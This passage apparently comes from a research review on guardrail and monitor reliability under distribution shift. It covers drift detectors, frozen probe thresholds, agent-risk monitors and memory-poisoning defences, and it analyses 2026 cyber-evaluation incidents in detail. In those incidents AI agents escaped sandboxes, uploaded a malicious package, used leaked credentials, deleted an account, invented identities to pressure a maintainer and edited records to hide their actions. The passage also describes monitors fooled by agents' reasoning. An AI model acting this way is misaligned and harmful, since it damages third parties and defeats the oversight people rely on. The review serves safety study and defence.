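Leong stresses that the study tests whether the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the shift were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would trigger the alarm by giving the later prompts much higher scores. A more worrying case is a classifier that gives a new kind of harm the same low scores as harmless text, as the guard models in the MOOD benchmark often did. The scores then don't change, so this monitor can't detect the problem.

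The software also cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, so in one of the five shifts, 200 of the 300 long texts reached the classifiers without the harmful request. In those texts, the monitor detected the harmless text around the request, so the shift did not test what its description suggests.

In the main test, every prompt changed at once. Leong also simulated streams in which only some prompts changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of prompts were of the new kind. A CUSUM reached the same detection rate with 4% new prompts, after about 930 prompts. With 12%, the CUSUM took 88 prompts, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes.

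Varied harmless traffic also caused problems. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. The CUSUM gave false alarms in every stream in one run on mixed traffic, but in only 6.6% of streams in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results, so the CUSUM's advantage on weak shifts may not hold in practice.

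In a smaller test, a monitor on the classifiers' embeddings detected all 120 shifts, each with the first full window of 100 prompts. That delay isn't comparable with the 39.7 above, because the embedding monitor started at the moment of the shift and its windows contained only new prompts. The monitor's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, based on 30 windows per classifier. The delay was the same for every shift, so it didn't reflect the shift's size.

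#### A silent failure in adapting to a shift

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adapt. For each prompt, it produces a set of labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time, and it abstains if the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe" or neither. To maintain that 90% rate under a shift, it reweights old examples as WATCH does, using a classifier trained to distinguish them from the new prompts.

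For three of the four safety classifiers, this step failed without an error message. The embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per prompt, and the system had only a few hundred examples. With so many numbers, it is easy to find a combination that perfectly separates old examples from new ones. Every old example then looks completely unlike the new prompts and gets the minimum weight, 0.1, which has the same effect as not weighting the examples at all.

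A standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, makes this failure look like success:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A high value usually means that the estimate draws on many examples. If 300 examples each have a weight of 0.1, the value is $30^2/3 = 300$, the highest possible for 300 examples.

When the prompts changed to paraphrases, the share of Llama Guard's label sets that contained the right label fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. On the public jailbreaks, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised the share from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this measurement for the other shifts, and with 128 numbers the weights collapsed again. The old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so these shares reflect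 a change in the right answers as well as in the inputs. A team that uses such weights should at least check that they vary.

### A frozen threshold on an updated model

A guardrail's threshold can become unreliable even if users send the same prompts as before. Some guardrails use a probe, a small linear classifier that calculates a score from a language model's internal activations and flags a prompt when the score reaches a threshold. If the provider replaces the model without updating the probe and threshold, the same prompt produces different activations and can get a different score.

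Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect for 16 updates of public models, two of them on two datasets. In each of the 18 cases, they set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, switched to the updated model, and scored the same prompts again. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten cases, fell by at least half in one, and changed by a smaller factor in the other seven. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

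The only fall came with the update of Mistral's 7B instruction-following model from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's false positives almost disappeared, but the share of harmful prompts it flagged also dropped from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous because people are unlikely to complain when a guardrail suddenly interrupts them less often.

Checking the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common test of a classifier, would not have revealed any of this. AUROC is the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one, and it never changed by more than 0.0058 in the 18 cases. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold now flags 9.2% of harmless prompts.

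Shire and Kim propose a check that uses stored harmless prompts and needs no new labels. It compares the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores before and after the update, and estimates how much the flagged share has changed:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $T$ is the threshold, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after. In the example, $G$ is about 9. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

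They tested $G$ on probes at many layers of the models in their first group of updates. $G$ flagged 92% of the damaged cases, meaning those in which the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same scores flagged more of the damaged cases than $G$ did but cleared only 54% of the rest. This is because it responds to any change in the scores, including changes that hardly affect the flagged share.

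The repair is simply to recalculate the threshold from the stored harmless prompts' new scores. In the first group of updates, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

Most updates in the first group turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. A company rarely makes such a large change to a running agent. Of the eight updates to models already trained to follow instructions, two changed the rate by a factor of two or more. The two groups also differ in data and prompt format, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. Two in eight is still often enough to justify rerunning the stored prompts after every update. For the maintenance agent, the check on the model's version could trigger the rerun automatically.

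### Estimating whether a guardrail's decision is right

Even a correctly set threshold doesn't show whether individual decisions are right. Checking them usually requires a person to read the inputs, which some companies have promised customers nobody will do. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested replacing the reviewer with a second model, which receives the input and the guardrail's decision and estimates whether the decision is right.

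They used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless prompts. To imitate a shift, they withheld one dataset at a time, built the second model from the other twelve, and tested it on the withheld one. The three guardrails were right on 58%, 68% and 69% of inputs, so someone who always trusted them would be right equally often. The best versions of the second model, which gave GPT-5.4 instructions and ten labelled examples, correctly judged whether the guardrails were right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time. The gains were uneven. For the guardrail Qwen3Guard, these versions did better than always trusting it on only six to eight of the 13 datasets.

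GPT-5.4 gave only verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues tested probability estimates with smaller models. Even the best of these models had confidence that differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. A company therefore can't average the estimates to learn how accurate its guardrail is in a new environment.

The estimates were more useful for ranking decisions. A company that wanted at most 10% of its accepted decisions to be wrong could accept between 24% and 36% of all decisions, depending on the guardrail, and would have to send the rest to another check. When the second model received only a scrambled fingerprint of each input, to protect privacy further, the share the company could accept fell below 2% for two of the guardrails.

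### Harm that builds up through permissible steps

An agent can also cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches a database, opens customers' emails, saves what it needs in a working file, and emails the result, including raw customer data, through an outside service.

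Sending an email is harmless before an agent has opened customer data but may leak that data afterwards. For a guardrail that receives only the proposed action, this resembles a concept shift within a single run. The guardrail can distinguish the two cases only if its input also includes the agent's earlier actions.

#### SafetyDrift

SafetyDrift summarises the agent's history in three facts: the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five levels, from "safe" through "mild", "elevated" and "critical" to "violated". For example, sensitive data plus an irreversible network action counts as a violation. A run that reaches this level stays there, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

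Dhodapkar and Pishori counted how often agents moved from each level to each other level in 285 recorded runs. If $M$ is the table of these probabilities, the chance of reaching a violation from level $i$ within $h$ steps is

$$\big[M^h\big]_{i,\,\text{violated}}.$$

At the mild level, an agent had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to the elevated level and a 13% chance of a violation. From the elevated level, the chance of a violation was 7% per step. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore $0.13 + 0.74 \times 0.13 + 0.13 \times 0.07$, or about 24%, and the chance within five steps is 46%.

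These averages combine types of task with very different risks. In communication tasks, an agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5% at every level. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type of task.

In a test on 72 other runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of the 38 runs with violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and 11.8% of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe ones. Giving that judge the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%. The monitor took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per step, and the judges took about 600 milliseconds.

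However, a much cruder rule would have done about as well. Of the 357 runs, 186 ended in a violation, and 180 of these were communication or data-handling tasks. Flagging every run of those two types, whatever the agent did, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. Most of the monitor's advantage over the judges may therefore come from having the task type as an input. Unlike the crude rule, the monitor has the practical benefit of letting an agent work until it reaches a risky level.

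The labels are also coarse. They record that the agent sent an email after it accessed sensitive data, but not whether the email contained any of that data. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, although some of those agents may have removed the private details before sending the email.

#### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar chain of probabilities but builds its states from task-specific conditions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The monitor intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

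They tested it on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task to estimate the probabilities:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but largely because it stopped the agent from finishing anything. The agent stayed far more useful when the monitor only warned it. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not report how often the monitor interrupted household runs that would have stayed safe.

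They do report false-alarm results for a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the monitor raised no false alarms and predicted every violation in seven scenarios, 0.01 to 15.8 seconds in advance. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning grew to 38.7 seconds, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive. A monitor that always raises an alarm can give arbitrarily early warnings, so only the results at the lowest threshold are evidence of useful prediction.

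#### DART: adding up changes in activations

Markov chains require someone to define the risky states beforehand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, instead measure how the model's activations change as new text arrives. Their method, DART, records a list of activations $h_i$ before each new message or tool result. From example runs, it finds a direction $u$ in which harmful text tends to move the activations, and adds up the movement along it:

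$$A_t = \sum_{i \le t} (h_{i+1}-h_i)\cdot u = (h_{t+1}-h_0)\cdot u.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $A_t$ exceeds a threshold. Several small movements can trigger it as easily as one large one.

This causes a problem on long runs, because harmless steps also move the activations slightly. If each contributes 0.3, ten add up to 3, more than a malicious instruction that contributes 2. DART therefore removes the average direction of harmless steps from $u$, and then the main directions in which those steps vary.

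The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In one benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, every message advances a harmful task. DART flagged all the attacks and 0% to 28% of harmless runs, depending on the model. In the other, ASEval, attackers hide one or two instructions in an otherwise normal run. DART flagged 60% to 85% of these attacks and no harmless runs. Without the correction for ordinary steps, it caught only 7% to 40% of the attacks.

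The threshold was supposed to produce false alarms in 10% of harmless runs, but the rate for one model was 28%, which shows that such a setting can carry over poorly even to new runs from the same benchmark. After an alarm, DART adds a warning to the agent's context. A quarter of the MT-AgentRisk attacks still succeeded, even though the monitor had flagged every one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final response was not a refusal, which is only a rough measure of harm.

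DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. It works only if the operator can access the model's activations, which excludes most agents that use a commercial model over the internet. A new model needs a new direction and threshold, and the results for frozen probes suggest that reusing the old ones would be risky.

#### DriftGuard: finding the memory responsible

Many agents store notes from earlier tasks and retrieve a few of them before each action, so a false or malicious note can influence the agent long after someone planted it. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that retrieves five notes. The most suspicious-looking note is harmless, while a routine-looking one contains an attacker's payment address.

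The most direct way to find the responsible note is to neutralise one note at a time, rerun the rest of the task and compare the results. This is too slow to do before every action, so the researchers did it in advance, three times for each note. They recorded whether neutralising the note changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or made a failed task succeed. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict these four effects from information available before the agent acts.

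With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless notes, DriftGuard flagged 48% to 73% of harmful ones across three benchmarks and three agents. Claude Opus 5, given a few examples, found 33% to 56%. For one agent on the hardest benchmark, about 4% of notes were harmful. Among 1,000 such notes, DriftGuard would flag 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, so four in five flags would be wrong. The whole defence, which also rewrites the flagged notes, added 1.5 seconds per task, while having a language model inspect every note added 8.5 seconds.

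Pan and colleagues neutralised notes one at a time, so their method may miss notes that cause harm only in combination. It also can't identify a missing note. In Yue's case, the agent deleted emails because its software had dropped an instruction, and every remaining note could have been harmless.

### Comparing the results

The detection rates in these studies have different denominators:

| Study | What counts as one case | Harmful or shifted cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
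|---|---|---|---|
| Leong | A stream of 800 prompts | 86.8%, with a quiet parallel stream | 2.0–9.5% of 500-prompt streams |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | A run of 2 to 25 steps | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, driving, 30% threshold | A simulated drive | 100% of seven scenarios | 0% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, MT-AgentRisk | A conversation | 100% | 0–28% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ASEval | A run with hidden instructions | 60–85% | 0% |
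| Pan and colleagues | A single retrieved note | 48–73% | 10%, by design |

Flagging 10% of harmless notes is much more disruptive than flagging 12% of harmless runs. An agent that retrieves four notes at each of ten steps would get about four false flags per run, while SafetyDrift would wrongly flag about one safe run in eight. The harmful cases also differ greatly. ASEval's attackers hide their instructions among ordinary steps, whereas SafetyDrift's communication tasks nearly always lead to a violation, as its rules define one.

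The four methods for agents also learned from much the same tasks or benchmarks they were tested on. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what happens when an agent moves to a new environment, where the recorded probabilities, directions and thresholds may be out of date. If the maintenance team trained SafetyDrift on runs from before the migration, its rules would still classify files on test machines as harmless scratch data. The agent would stay at the "safe" level while it deleted customer records, unless a disk scan corrected the classification first.

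## Agents judging their own environment

A capable agent might notice that its rules no longer fit. The maintenance agent lists folders and reads file names before it deletes anything, so it could find invoices on a machine labelled "test" even if no guardrail scans the disk. To use this evidence, it would have to recognise what the invoices mean, change its plan, and know what it is permitted to do. Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 accidentally put agents in a similar position, and agents failed at each of these steps.

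### What happened in the tests

Before releasing a new model, AI companies measure how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on a fictional company's machine. Attacking is acceptable because the systems are fake, so one of the exercise's operating conditions is that the environment is sealed.

That condition was false in the tests described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search for the flag. In seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours, models got into real organisations' systems:

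- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that test new packages, but one leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
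- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target on the internet, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a second misconfiguration prevented this, and it eventually entered an outside system.

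The set-up was wrong from the start, as at PocketOS, so there was no change in it to detect. But the agents' circumstances changed during each run, when their actions began to affect real machines. For Mythos 5, this happened at about action 30 of 1,881. The set-up can also become unsafe after someone has checked it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that anyone can register a real web address matching a fictional name, and recommends reviewing each exercise before every run.

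In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. By September, the company had concluded that the models themselves had two faults. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing (biased reasoning), and they were willing to risk harm to finish the task (recklessness). Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

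### Recognising the evidence

Mythos 5 could usually identify real systems when it examined the evidence piece by piece. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident, without the preceding history, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%.

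Anthropic attributes the difference to bias from the context, but some of that context was legitimate evidence. The separate copies did not see the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, and an agent that trusts its operator should give such a claim some weight. The copies also had to answer a direct question, which the original model could ignore. The gap between 79% and 1% therefore probably exaggerates the bias.

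Other results suggest that the prompt was not the whole explanation. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. The prompt had not changed, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

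Part of the decline coincided with a compaction, the kind of step that erased Yue's instruction about her inbox. The share rose again to about 40% after another compaction, so condensing the agent's history can change its judgment in either direction.

The model's answers also depended on who it expected to read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A monitor that only asks an agent whether its environment is real may therefore get different answers even when the evidence is the same.

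The research model tried much harder to find out, spending about 50,000 tokens on the question and running experiments on the network. Some evidence, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that it was on the real internet, but some replies seemed to arrive too quickly. The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It had interpreted 31% of the evidence as signs of the real internet, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each item on its own. When the researchers replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

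Training may have contributed, because many training environments are simulations and a model that assumes it is in one will usually have been right. Suppose an agent starts out believing that one environment in a thousand is real, then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the environment is real rises only to about 9%. An agent that calculates this correctly should still stop, because a 9% chance of attacking a real company is far too high.

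Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning, correctly, that the websites were simulated. These made up about 0.025% of episodes. The company has not identified a single cause of the biased reasoning.

### From recognition to action

Recognising a real system helps only if the agent then behaves differently. To test whether it does, the researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from chosen points with edited tool outputs. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, it said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with signs of a real system, compared with about 11% without them. But it still acted against systems outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with the signs, much the same as without them. In one case it considered that it might have found the real package index, but wrote that it was "proceeding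 regardless".

The model did change its behaviour when the researchers added a line to the tool output saying that the host was on the public internet and was not an emulation. It then never uploaded the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. Few real systems come with such a label, so an agent that needs one to stop will often carry on.

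The research model had seemed more dependable because it stopped unprompted once it recognised a real company, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. However, when the researchers replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, but it might never stop if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

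The evidence affected whether the research model stopped. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real. It therefore had trouble concluding that the target was real, rather than acting on that conclusion. For Mythos 5, even saying that a target might be real made little difference.

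Allowing the model to stop also made a large difference. In another experiment, the research model's instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the original run. An agent that has to choose between an impossible task and a doubtful target may persuade itself that the target is legitimate, so a working stop command is itself a safety measure.

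### Real and permitted

When the researchers questioned Opus 4.7 during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that its target was real, but it also claimed in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It often assumed that the real company had made an arrangement with the organisers, because the system was reachable from the exercise network and had the expected name.

The researchers replayed the moment when it found the company, adding different evidence each time:

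| Evidence added | Engaged the real system | Went beyond reading pages or data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% | 17% |
| A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real hardly mattered because the model already believed it was, but evidence about authorisation mattered a great deal. When the researchers asked who had granted its authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Without such a question, it considered ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of replays.

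For most working agents, asking whether an action is authorised is more useful than asking whether the system is real. An assistant that books flights or repairs software routinely works with real systems, so learning that a system is real gives it no reason to stop. The maintenance agent could correctly identify customer records and still delete them if it took the label "test" as permission.

The wording of a rule can make this mistake more or less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated. The maintenance team should likewise write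 "do not delete customer records" rather than "test machines hold no customer records", because only the first still applies after the migration.

#### Reminders that fade

Even a clear instruction loses influence as the agent continues working. The researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run near points where it had taken harmful actions, and inserted a message restricting it to the systems named in its task. They varied how many turns the model took between receiving the message and reaching the action:

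| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns are a tiny part of a run with 1,881 actions. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum, and it observed the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The extra sentence that helped Llama-3.3 stay within its scope in Lei and colleagues' tests also came right after each question, so that result does not show that a reminder's effect lasts.

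An operator could repeat the reminder before every action, but Mythos 5 ignored even the most recent one in 10% of replays. A precondition check that blocks connections outside the exercise doesn't weaken as the agent's history grows.

### Newer models

Anthropic then tested whether other models would behave the same way in a complete simulation. A language model acting as an automated auditor created capture-the-flag exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope. It also created coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs.

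| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag exercises | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But in the capture-the-flag exercises they took severely harmful actions somewhat more often than the older Opus 4.7, so newer models did not improve steadily. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the models' exact ranking, because the results depend on how the auditor works.

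The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because the auditor tries to provoke harmful behaviour. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face an impossible task with unclear limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Some may have noticed, for example, that a language model had written the messages supposedly sent by people. Even with better statistics, the test can't show whether they would also judge the real internet to be simulated.

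Replaying the original incidents partly avoids this problem because those transcripts contain evidence from real systems. Anthropic gave each model the history up to a decisive step and recorded whether it went ahead. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of replays, depending on the incident. Opus 5 declined every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost never in the research model incident. However, these replays lasted only one turn, and the models were continuing another model's work, which may affect them differently than continuing their own would.

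Different training probably explains some of the improvement. Certain exercises reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left some of these out of Mythos 5's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made models lazy, and now calls that a mistake. A version trained with a wider set of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, but it still sometimes reasoned its way to conclusions the evidence didn't support.

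### Google's and AISI's reports

Google's Gemini was involved in similar incidents during exercises built by Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026 and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment.

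This resembles the position Anthropic took in July and later revised. Google may still be right about Gemini, and three incidents that ended with the model stopping are better evidence than one. But the research model's 5.5% shows that a model can stop once and usually continue when someone replays the same situation. Gemini also recognised its mistake only after it had gained access, so its judgment limited the intrusions but did not prevent them.

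The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in late July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. A false claim about internet access can't explain the incident, because AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools.

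In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its own four incidents, so AISI's case is more worrying in that respect.

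According to AISI, the evidence is mixed on whether the agents knew they were acting on real targets. It is clearer that their instructions were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed systems inside and outside the scope of the exercise, but did not specify how agents could use the internet. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding its scope. Faulty instructions can't explain every case, because some agents exceeded their scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

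Most of this evidence comes from organisations investigating their own models or tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-October that METR's researchers had received access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR appears to have published no findings on the incidents by then. AISI also intends to have METR review AISI's own case.

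### Independent monitors

A monitor can compensate for an agent's misjudgment only if it can reach a different conclusion. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could see the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, tool calls and results. The agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well.

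Suppose an agent misjudges its environment in 10% of dangerous situations, and a monitor also misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both fail in 1% of the situations. If the monitor adopts the agent's interpretation, both fail in 10%, and the monitor adds no protection.

However, hiding the agent's reasoning is not always better. The same monitor flagged the research model's run only because that model had noticed the harm and described it. The harm may have been hard to identify from the actions alone. A team could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate any run that either version flags. This would catch more incidents but produce more false alarms.

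Anthropic also tested the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which was not active during the incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the last figure is low because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the classifier had instructions not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. The classifier was separate from the agent but relied on the same assumption about the environment. An independent monitor therefore needs its own information about the environment as well as its own model.

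The denial rates do not directly measure how much harm the classifier would have prevented. In a limited number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying something similar, which the classifier usually denied too. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. The research model rarely resumed its attack after a denial, but the classifier denied so few of its actions that it might have done serious damage before the first denial.

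Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which stop people from using its models for attacks, would have ended all three runs without detecting the change in environment. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. They were responding to the exercise itself, so testers could not have run it with the classifiers switched on. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging but weak evidence about future incidents, because Anthropic designed the monitors with these failures in mind.

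Such incidents are hard to detect among ordinary attack exercises, partly because they are rare. Irregular says they occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even if a monitor caught every incident and wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary runs, it would produce at least 100 false alarms for each real incident.

Network traffic is a better source of evidence because it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic found its four incidents only by searching old transcripts, up to seven months later. AISI's agents were allowed to use the internet, so a monitor had to distinguish harmful connections from legitimate ones. In Irregular's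 sealed exercises, any connection to a public address would have been enough to justify an alarm. For Mythos 5, that alarm could have come at about action 30, more than 1,300 actions before the model published the package.

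## What a guardrail should do when an alarm sounds

An alarm helps only if it changes what the agent can do next, and people who wait for the alarm before choosing that change tend to choose late. On 8 July 2015, customers of two New York stock exchanges began losing their connections to the trading systems. The exchanges' monitors raised alerts from 10:45, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018), which sanctioned the exchanges. By 11:14 the problem had reached 22 of their 25 primary trading units, but the exchanges didn't suspend trading until 11:32. Until then they kept labelling prices as available for automatic trading even though many customers couldn't reach them. They had no adequate standard for when to remove the label, and adopted one afterwards.

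A team can choose an agent's responses in advance. From mildest to most severe, the main ones are:

| Response | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm and continue | Losing the records people need to trace damage later | Almost nothing, but it prevents no harm |
| Gather more evidence | Acting on a false alarm | Seconds or minutes, in which harm can continue unless the guardrail holds the doubtful action |
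| Require approval | Dangers that a person can recognise and software can't | Delay, people's time, and less careful review as requests pile up |
| Remove irreversible actions | Damage that nobody can undo | Storage for undoing things, and a wait for any task that needs those actions |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Mistakes in the agent's planning or judgment | Most of what made the agent useful |
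| Stop | Anything the agent might do next | All of the agent's work, plus harm from tasks it leaves unfinished |

The order is only approximate. Approving every action by hand may cost a company far more than taking away one deletion command.

Bensalem and colleagues describe an agent's freedom with three settings, which they call its autonomy envelope: the level of autonomy, the permitted tools, and the number of steps before the next checkpoint. An alarm can tighten each setting separately. The maintenance agent might go from 500 actions between checkpoints to 20, or keep its 500 actions but lose the deletion tool. Bensalem and colleagues also require that worsening conditions never give the agent more freedom.

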